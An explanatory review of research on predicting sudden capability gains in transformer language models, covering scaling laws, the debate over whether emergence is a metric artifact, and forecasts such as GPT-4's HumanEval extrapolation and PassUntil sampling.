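# Predicting Sudden Capability Gains in Transformer Models from Scale and Training Compute

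## What emergence is and what a forecast must predict

In research on large language models, emergence is the appearance of an ability that smaller or less trained models lacked almost completely. For example, a model of one size fails nearly every three-digit addition problem, while a larger model of the same design solves most of them. Over the same range of sizes, the models' average skill at predicting text improves smoothly, and engineers can estimate it in advance from small trial runs. Forecasting the sudden gains would also help developers, who pay for a large model before they know what it will be able to do. Such forecasts matter for safety too. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of finding and exploiting critical software vulnerabilities, an ability that would be harder to handle if it appeared suddenly than if it developed gradually and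 visibly.

### Training, compute and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far and its parameters, adjustable numbers that start at random values, to compute a probability for each possible next token. At each training step, a program runs a batch of text through the model, compares the probabilities with the tokens that actually followed, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. Nobody programs in rules for grammar or addition. The long first phase of training, on general text, is called pretraining.

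Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the whole process takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual estimate. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the nudges costs about twice as much again, so the total is six:

C ≈ 6ND

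where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

"Scale" can mean either N or C, and two models can differ greatly in N while having about the same C. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters of an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as many tokens, so its training compute was about the same as Gopher's.

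Pretraining loss measures how good the predictions are. Suppose a model processes "The cat sat down" and gives "cat" a probability of 0.10 after "The", "sat" 0.25 after "The cat", and "down" 0.50 after "The cat sat". The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 2.30, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average, 1.46, is the loss on this sentence. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Some papers call this quantity log-perplexity.

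Because the loss is averaged over all tokens, it can hide a sudden gain in one ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on some ability, and that the model suddenly acquires it, so that the probability of the right answer on those tokens goes from 0.01 to 0.90. The loss on each of them falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045, too little to notice on a training curve. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that abilities also arrive smoothly.

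A scaling law is a formula, fitted to finished training runs, that relates loss to parameters, data or compute. For models with ample data, Kaplan and colleagues found a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whether the starting point is a million parameters or a billion. On logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line, so extending it to a larger model takes only a ruler. It can't hold forever, though, because it would eventually carry the loss to zero, and real text is never perfectly predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a version with a floor to more than 400 models:

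L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. The term with N is the penalty for a finite model, and the term with D is the penalty for a finite amount of training. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) applied the Hoffmann formula to runs larger than those used to fit it, and even this forecast became less accurate as the gap in compute widened.

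Loss is easier to predict than performance on downstream tasks, which test what a model can do, such as arithmetic or answering exam questions. A scaling law for loss has no term for these tasks, so a forecast needs a further step to connect loss to task performance.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved partway through training, so researchers can later test the model as it was at that step. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each: one before training, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens. From step 1,000 on, neighboring checkpoints are therefore about 2.1 billion tokens apart, and researchers cannot use them to date the arrival of an ability more precisely than that.

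A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial parameter values and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models, even though they use the same design and the same text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original runs, there are ten seeds per size, which is enough to examine whether an ability depends on the seed.

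### How an attention head works

Several of the cases trace sudden gains to one component of the transformer, the attention head. Heads are the parts that move information from one token's position to another's. For the current token, a head computes a score for each token up to that point, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, each score measures the match between a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from the other one. The conversion to weights is a function called softmax:

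weight of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all the tokens)

In the earlier example, "The cat sat down", consider the head working at the position of "down". Early in training, the scores are all roughly equal, so we can treat them as zero. Suppose training then raises the score of "cat" to 3.

| Token | Score at first | Weight at first | Score later | Weight later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
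| The | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| cat | 0 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.87 |
| sat | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| down | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |

The head's output starts as an even blend of four tokens, including "cat", and later becomes almost entirely "cat". The set of weights is the head's attention pattern, which is sparse when nearly all the weight is on a few tokens. The best-known head with a sparse pattern is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

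Length makes a large difference here. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, write the weight on a single relevant token as

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa))

where T is the number of tokens and Δa is the lead of the relevant token's score over the rest. Four tokens and a lead of 3 give the 0.87 in the table. With 512 tokens the same lead gives less than 0.04, and the head needs a lead of about 8.1 to reach 0.87. It also starts further back, with a weight of 1/512 on the token that matters. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that this slow start is why abilities that need sparse attention tend to arrive late and all at once.

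### Two kinds of emergence, and grokking

Most papers use the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), where Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". CSET points out that this wording leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, which they plainly intended to include. Taken literally, it would cover an ability that grew a little with every increase in size. The paper's fuller description includes both properties. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance, and nobody would have predicted the rise by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

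That last condition rules out only one method of forecasting, extending the curve of task scores. An ability can be emergent in this sense and may still be predictable from pretraining loss, a finer measure of the same task, or the model's attention patterns.

Used broadly, "emergence" covers everything a neural network learns, because people design only the architecture and the training procedure. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe this habit of applying the word to whatever develops implicitly during next-token training. That use may describe deep learning fairly, but it is useless for forecasting because it doesn't separate abilities that grow steadily from those that jump. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the word for cases in which successful performance goes along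 with new, compressed representations inside the network, as fluid dynamics compresses the motion of molecules. A sudden jump on a benchmark is neither necessary for this kind of emergence nor enough to establish it, so a forecaster can work on sudden gains without first settling whether they meet this standard. Wei's definition remains the usual one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it, alongside the objection that some jumps come from the choice of metric.

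Emergence in Wei's sense is emergence over scale, which researchers identify by testing finished models of different sizes once each. Emergence over training is a sudden gain within a single run, which they identify by testing a series of checkpoints from one model. An ability's point of emergence is the scale or training step at which it first appears.

A sudden gain during training can produce a sudden gain across model sizes. Suppose a small model would need 200,000 steps to acquire an ability, a larger one would need 90,000, and both runs stop at step 143,000. Anyone who tests only the finished models will find the ability only in the larger one and may conclude that it requires size, when the small model just needed more training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the Pythia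 models, where larger models acquire the same abilities earlier on average. Some tasks may still be beyond a small network however long it trains.

Grokking also looks like a sudden gain, but it is a different phenomenon. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. The model got the training equations almost perfectly right in under 1,000 steps, but took nearly 1,000,000 to do as well on the held-out equations. In grokking, generalization to new examples improves late and suddenly, after the model has already fitted its training data. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) does not count it as grokking if training loss and test loss improve together from the start.

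The sudden gains at issue here mostly lack that gap. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks with a fresh batch of examples at every step. The models had no fixed set of examples to memorize, so training loss and test loss were nearly identical. Both barely moved for a stretch, called a plateau, and then dropped sharply. Pretraining on a very large body of text is closer to this case than to Power's, because a model that never finishes its first pass through the text has little chance to fit the examples first and generalize afterwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) groups grokking and abrupt drops together as phase transitions over training time. This is mathematically reasonable, but the difference matters to someone monitoring a run, because an abrupt drop shows up in the training loss on the task, while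 grokking begins after that loss has stopped being informative.

### Four things a forecast could predict

"Predicting emergence" can mean any of four claims about an ability:

1. whether it appears at all, in a model of a given size and length of training;
2. at what scale it appears, in parameters or in compute;
3. at what training step it appears within a run;
4. how strong it becomes, as a score on some test.

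The cases below are judged by which of these they predict, because success at one guarantees little about the others. Extrapolating that a planned model will score 60 percent on a coding test predicts how strong the skill will be, but not the training step at which it will appear. A theory of how long a plateau lasts predicts that step without giving a score.

Wei and colleagues note that better training data may bring out an ability in a smaller model or with less compute, so a forecast of scale applies only to one combination of training data and model design. Whether an ability appears at all may depend on the random seed, in which case the forecast should be a probability, such as seven runs in ten. A forecast of the training step needs a definition of first appearance. Baherwani and colleagues find the first checkpoint at which the correct token is the model's most probable next token,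 and place the point of emergence midway between that checkpoint and the one before.

A numerical prediction is stronger evidence if it is recorded before the larger model is tested, because a curve fitted to existing models can match them very well and still fail on the next one. CSET observes that the smoother metrics that make past jumps look gradual came only after researchers had found the jumps. Zucchet and colleagues raise the same complaint about progress measures in general.

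## Sudden gains on BIG-bench tasks and the dispute over measurement

Much of the evidence for emergence with scale comes from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers assembled to test language models. Larger models did steadily better on most tasks. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) recounts that on some tasks, scores stayed near zero over a range of model sizes and then jumped. Wei and colleagues collected such cases from BIG-bench and other tests, and listed the smallest model in each family that clearly beat chance. The models got no extra training for the tasks below. The prompt usually contained a few solved examples and then a new question, a method called few-shot prompting.

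| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

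MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's left-to-right design was the cause, and they suggested training a model of similar size that uses the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same left-to-right design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, which showed that GPT-3's developers had misinterpreted its score even though they knew the model well.

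The compute figures in the table are rough. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the ability to do longer sums could have appeared anywhere in a nearly 14-fold range of compute. The thresholds also differ between model families. On a BIG-bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA did so at about 10²³. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, even though LaMDA and GPT-3 models with more parameters and more training compute did not.

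Knowing the type of task doesn't help much in predicting sudden gains either. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand into emergent, smoothly improving, flat and unclear. Analogical reasoning and truthfulness had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic had a fairly low share, even though it supplied some of the earliest examples of emergence, and logical reasoning did not stand out.

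### Measuring a breakthrough

Sorting curves by eye is subjective, so the BIG-bench paper of 2022 also used a formula. Breakthroughness compares the total gain across a model family with the typical gain from one model to the next:

breakthroughness = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

The sign is negative if the lowest-scoring model is larger than the highest-scoring one. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The steps between scores are 5, 10 and 70 points, so breakthroughness is the total gain of 85 divided by the median step of 10, or 8.5. If the scores rose evenly from 5 to 90, it would be 3. A companion measure, linearity, is high when the score responds smoothly to scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures to pick out the most sudden and the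 smoothest curves among its training runs.

Breakthroughness depends on the order of the models by size but not on how far apart their sizes are. A family with a wide gap in its sizes can get a high value just because nobody trained the models in between. The formula also only describes jumps that have already happened, so it can't forecast one.

### Smooth loss, sudden skills

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, called it paradoxical that performance on some tasks jumps suddenly while loss follows predictable scaling laws over the same ranges of scale. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent. On MMLU, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30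 percent, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent.

A single task, like the rare token in the earlier example, is too small a part of the average to change it noticeably. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a day's conditions are harder to predict than a seasonal average.

Wei and colleagues checked whether models were improving along the flat part of these curves by computing the loss of LaMDA models on the correct answers to six emergent BIG-bench tasks. Up to about 10²² FLOP, the usual scores stayed near chance but the loss was already falling, so the small models were getting better at the tasks. On the three tasks that call for a written answer, the loss curve also bent at the scale where the scores began to rise sharply. However, Wei and colleagues could not use this improvement to predict where the jump in scores would come.

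### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring may account for both the suddenness and the surprise. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly with scale. The probability p of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens, and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, then

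accuracy ≈ p^L

This treats errors on different tokens as independent. The authors acknowledge that they aren't, and use the formula as an approximation. For an answer of 10 tokens it gives:

| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token | Answers fully right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |

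Raising per-token accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80 halves the number of wrong tokens but raises exact-match accuracy by only about ten points. The smaller step from 0.80 to 0.95 adds almost fifty. A chart of exact-match accuracy therefore seems to show a breakthrough after a period of little progress.

The same reasoning applies to the three-digit additions. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting each digit right about 22, 43 and 93 percent of the time. This is still a large improvement, but far less abrupt than the rise in whole-answer accuracy.

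A small test makes gains look more sudden. A model with a true accuracy of 0.6 percent has about a 55 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and so appearing to have no ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 60 right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also attribute the apparent jumps to the small number of large models, which leaves few data points on the upper part of the curve.

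If this account is right, a forecaster should extrapolate p and then raise it to the power L. This turns a small relative error in p into a relative error about L times as large in accuracy. On the 10-token task, for example, someone who predicts p = 0.95 when the true value is 0.93 will forecast 60 percent accuracy, but the model will score 48 percent.

### Three tests of the argument

The first test gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. This made the curves much smoother. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. As the formula predicts,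 accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length.

Berti and colleagues dispute this, pointing out that 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and that an answer of 2724 is only one token away but wrong by 7,000. Edit distance may therefore measure resemblance to the right answer more than skill at addition. They also object that the charts with extra test questions use a logarithmic axis for accuracy, on which a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent looks modest. I think this second objection is weaker for forecasting, because p^L implies a smooth curve on that axis, which is what a forecaster wants. A bigger problem is that the family had only four publicly available models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, which is too few to establish much about the shape of a curve.

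The second test was a survey of BIG-bench results. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found possible emergence under at most 5 of 39. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in Wei's hand-labeled list came from two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The latter gives one point if the right option has the highest probability and zero otherwise. LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared when the three researchers rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

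The count of 5 out of 39 depends on the cutoff. Berti and colleagues note that the survey required a breakthroughness above 100, and their own example of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent falls far below that. They think values from 20 to 100 might reasonably count as well. They also note that the Brier comparison covered only three tasks, one of which was not emergent under the original metric. The 92 percent figure is harder to dismiss, but it would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use those two metrics.

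A separate concern with the survey is that a few jumps would probably appear through noise alone, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations to look through.

For the third test, the researchers tried to produce emergence in image-processing models, where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar jump from transformers that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when every character in a sequence was right. These results show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not that the jumps in language models arose that way. The researchers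 acknowledge in their limitations section that language models may still have real emergent abilities.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

The p^L formula doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single token. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied these tests with five model families and twelve benchmarks. They followed each question through the steps that turn a model's output into a score:

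1. The model assigns a log probability to the right option, out of everything it could write next.
2. Exponentiating this gives an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right option's share.
4. The question counts as correct if that share is the largest.

Step 3 is the first step that depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the right option has a probability of 0.4, the model is correct when three wrong options have 0.2 each, but incorrect when one wrong option has the remaining 0.6.

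A model can even improve on the right option and lose the question. Here are two invented models:

| | Right option | Wrong options | Share of right option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.40 | correct |
| Larger model | 0.10 | 0.15, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.33 | incorrect |

The larger model gives the right option five times as much probability, so its loss on that option falls from 3.9 to 2.3. But it also gives more probability to a plausible wrong option. This is realistic because Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows. For a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

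To see how much this matters, they computed the correlation between training compute and score separately for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right option. Step 2 didn't change the rank correlations, since exponentiating keeps the models in the same order. After step 3, only about 40 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and step 4 weakened the link further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

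The Brier score did little to help. It is calculated from the shares in step 3, so it is also affected by the uncertainty about the wrong options. In the invented example, it worsens from 0.48 to 0.71 (lower is better). This complicates the earlier advice to use continuous metrics. Switching to the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps, but a smoother curve for a whole benchmark can still be hard to extrapolate if scores on individual questions are only loosely related to compute.

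The errors also don't cancel out over many questions. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was nearly as probable as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they don't know whether such trends would extrapolate well.

Wei and colleagues had seen signs of the same problem. On three emergent multiple-choice tasks, the average log probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together across the smaller LaMDA models. They separated at a certain scale, and accuracy rose at that scale. A forecaster who tracked only the log probabilities of right answers would have missed the separation.

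### Jumps that remain under continuous scoring

If scoring explained every jump, each one would disappear under a suitable continuous metric. Wei and colleagues tried metrics with partial credit on three BIG-bench tasks with written answers, and performance still rose sharply at about the same scale. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a metric that gives partial credit can still be far from linear. Two of the metrics they used, BLEU and ROUGE, reward overlap between the model's text and a reference answer. Simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that both can change sharply when the error rate per token changes only a little.

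The loss is a better test. Wei's blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of a task that involves transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss on the correct answers has a large kink that someone extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted. All-or-nothing scoring can't have caused this kink.

Later experiments also suggest that the choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden gain. Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability of a single correct token and found sharp rises both during training and across model sizes. This measure doesn't require a long answer to be entirely correct or compare the correct answer with wrong options. Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues review, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts. The loss on held-out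 data changed abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain proportion of biographies in the mix. Zhao and colleagues found that the scores of runs with different random seeds can form two separate clusters even when the metric is continuous.

Sun and Wang (2025), as Berti and colleagues report, analyzed thousands of models from a public leaderboard on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. The trends were continuous, although some rose and fell in waves. However, pooling models with different designs and training data would smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes, just as averaging many children's heights hides their growth spurts. The result is therefore evidence against a universal threshold for each benchmark, but much weaker evidence about what happens within one model family.

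The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metric choice explains only some of the reported cases, which seems right to me. That explanation fits long arithmetic answers well, but not the kink in the transliteration loss or the jumps in single-token probability.

### Whether a smoother score would have helped

A smooth metric helps a forecaster only if they know to measure it before the sudden gain. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. Jump height grows steadily with practice, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Anyone who measures height can predict the success. But for many real tasks, especially those with long chains of reasoning, nobody knows beforehand which components to measure. The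 right ones may become clear only after some model has solved the task.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the related complaint to Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. For exact match on answers of known length, p^L provides a partial answer. It is much less helpful for tasks that require writing a working program, since many different programs can be correct and a single mistake may or may not matter.

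One continuous score may offer an early sign of a sudden gain. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a variant of the Brier score to sort a task's questions by how well models below the threshold do on them. As scale increases, performance on the hardest questions gets worse and then recovers, while performance on the easiest improves, dips and then climbs steadily. The average can stay flat while the two groups move in opposite directions, so a forecaster who looks only at the average will miss both trends.

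People who use a model may not care about the smooth score. Wei points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is no more useful than −2.591, even though it is closer. The software exploits that worry safety researchers also either work or don't. This is a good reason to keep measuring all-or-nothing success, but it doesn't make that success unpredictable, because forecasters can still measure the smooth score.

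Wei accepts this and says a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it predicted the score people care about. When the post appeared, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Wei suggests testing this by taking the loss and accuracy of several small models, predicting the loss of a large one, and converting that predicted loss into an accuracy before testing the large model.

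## GPT-4's coding score and other forecasts made from smaller models

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast much like the one Wei suggests, except that OpenAI extrapolated a test score directly instead of predicting the loss first. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives a model the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. An attempt passes only if the finished code passes all of the problem's automatic checks. The pass rate is the fraction of attempts that pass.

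### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI trained smaller models by similar methods, measured their pass rates and fitted a power law:

−(mean log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The left side shrinks as models improve, and it would be zero if every attempt passed. Here is an invented example:

| Compute, relative to the planned model | Minus mean log pass rate | Typical pass rate |
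|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1/1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% |

The first increase in compute is a hundredfold and halves the number in the middle column, which makes k about 0.15. The second is a thousandfold and cuts the number to about 35 percent of its previous value. The last column alone shows two models near zero and then a jump, but a forecaster who trusts the formula can calculate the third row from the first two.

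The formula is closely related to p^L, the earlier formula for answers of L tokens. The negative log of p^L is L times the loss per token, so if that loss follows a power law with no floor, the negative log does too.

The forecast was based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished and used only information from before training began, which makes the forecast stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But OpenAI published the predictions and the results together, so outsiders have to rely on its account of the timing.

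OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report charts the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's score was very close to the fitted line. OpenAI describes the other five forecasts as almost as good, with the main exception of the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The report doesn't give the size of the forecast errors. It also omits GPT-4's size and training compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

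The forecast was also for the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates on individual problems, not for its published HumanEval score of 67 percent. The two measures can differ widely. If a model passes one problem 90 percent of the time and another 0.1 percent of the time, its average pass rate is 45 percent, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a rate gives 3 percent.

The choice of problems is a more serious limit. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI kept only problems and models for which every model solved every problem at least once in many attempts. This rule excludes any problem that small models never solve but a large model suddenly does, which would be the clearest case of emergence. OpenAI suspected that the power law also holds for the excluded problems, but had no way to check.

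The same report includes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In this task, called hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even if it turned out badly. In every example in the prompt, the outcome matched the odds, so the model could learn to judge by the outcome instead. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, and extending that trend would have predicted a low score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did far better than any of those models. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* documents similar reversals on hard questions, but a forecaster can't work out which downward trends will turn, or at what scale, just from knowing that reversals occur.

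### Measuring pass rates of one in 10,000

OpenAI could not estimate the very low pass rates of its hardest problems. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method for measuring such rates. A model answers a question repeatedly until r of its answers pass, and the estimated pass rate is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. In practice r is 1 or 2, and sampling stops after 10,000 attempts on HumanEval and 100,000 on the paper's other tests, even if fewer than r answers have passed.

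A model that solves each problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 98 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 164 such problems with one attempt at each. If it instead retries one problem until it succeeds, it will need about 10,000 attempts, and a success on the 10,000th gives an estimated success rate of 0.01 percent. A better model might need only 2,500. Both models would probably score zero on the test, but repeated sampling can show that the better one succeeds four times as often.

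An estimate based on one success is noisy. For this model, the first success comes before attempt 513 about 5 percent of the time and after attempt 29,956 about as often. The estimates are also too high on average, because an early lucky success raises r/K sharply. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the average estimate is about 9 in 10,000 with r = 1 and about 2 in 10,000 with r = 2. Using more questions reduces the noise but not this bias. With a limit of 10,000 attempts, 37 percent of runs would end without a success, while a limit of 100,000 would almost always be enough.

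Estimating the pass rate from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a reference answer would take less compute. Hu and colleagues reject this method because many different programs can solve the same problem, and even the same string can be split into tokens in several ways.

The forecast used two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. One series was trained on code and the other on a mix of code and other text. In each series, the results of the six smaller models were the basis for predicting the performance of the largest. The tests were HumanEval, Date Understanding, which measures reasoning about dates, and Emoji Movie, in which the model names the film that a row of emojis describes.

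Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of fit. The simpler one extrapolates the average pass rate over all questions. The other extrapolates each question separately and then averages the results, because pass rates can rise at very different speeds on different questions. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4 percent for the smallest model to 80 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.8 percent. Where successes were too rare to fit a curve, they used the loss on the reference answer to fill in the estimate.

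| Test (training data) | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval (mix) | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding (mix) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (mix) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The abstract highlights the first row, where the question-by-question forecast was off by only 0.05 percent of the actual rate, the best of the four results. The same method missed by about 3, 2 and 19 percent on the others, and on Emoji Movie the simpler fit did better. The extrapolation was also short. By the 6ND formula, the 2.4-billion-parameter model used about 2.5 times as much compute as the next largest, while the six smaller models already covered an 1,800-fold range. Hu and colleagues say a developer could make the forecast before training the largest model, since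 it needs nothing from that run, but they do not mention registering it in advance as OpenAI did.

The power law fails on some other tasks. In one set of eight, Unnatural In-context Learning, a model must infer an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, improvement accelerated with scale in a way the power law does not allow, so a forecast fitted to the smallest models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

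Hu and colleagues prove that if a model must get every step of a task right, and its success rate on each step follows the power law, then improvement on the whole task slows relative to the law. The easy steps drive the early gains, and the hardest step later limits the overall success rate. This is the opposite of a common explanation for sudden gains, which attributes them to the need to get every step right.

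Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a network contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that success depends on the best one. A mechanism that is nearly useless in small models can improve faster than the others and eventually become the best. Curves with two mechanisms fit the data better than the simple law, but they also have more adjustable constants, and Hu and colleagues call their own test of the idea superficial. If they are right, measuring small models more carefully won't solve the problem, because the measured pass rate comes almost entirely from the mechanism that will later be overtaken.

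### Finetuning small models to find the point of emergence

Repeated sampling doesn't help with multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide any small improvement. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) worked on this harder case, where every available model scores at or near chance. To predict the scale at which an ability appears, they finetuned the models, training them further on examples of one task.

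Finetuned models rose above chance at smaller sizes and with less training than the same models given an ordinary few-shot prompt. This is plausibly because finetuning adjusts the parameters to the task, while a prompted model relies on what it learned from general text. Snell and colleagues tried other ways to cause this shift and found that changing the parameters was an important factor. They don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change that more pretraining would also have caused, or only brings out an ability the model already has.

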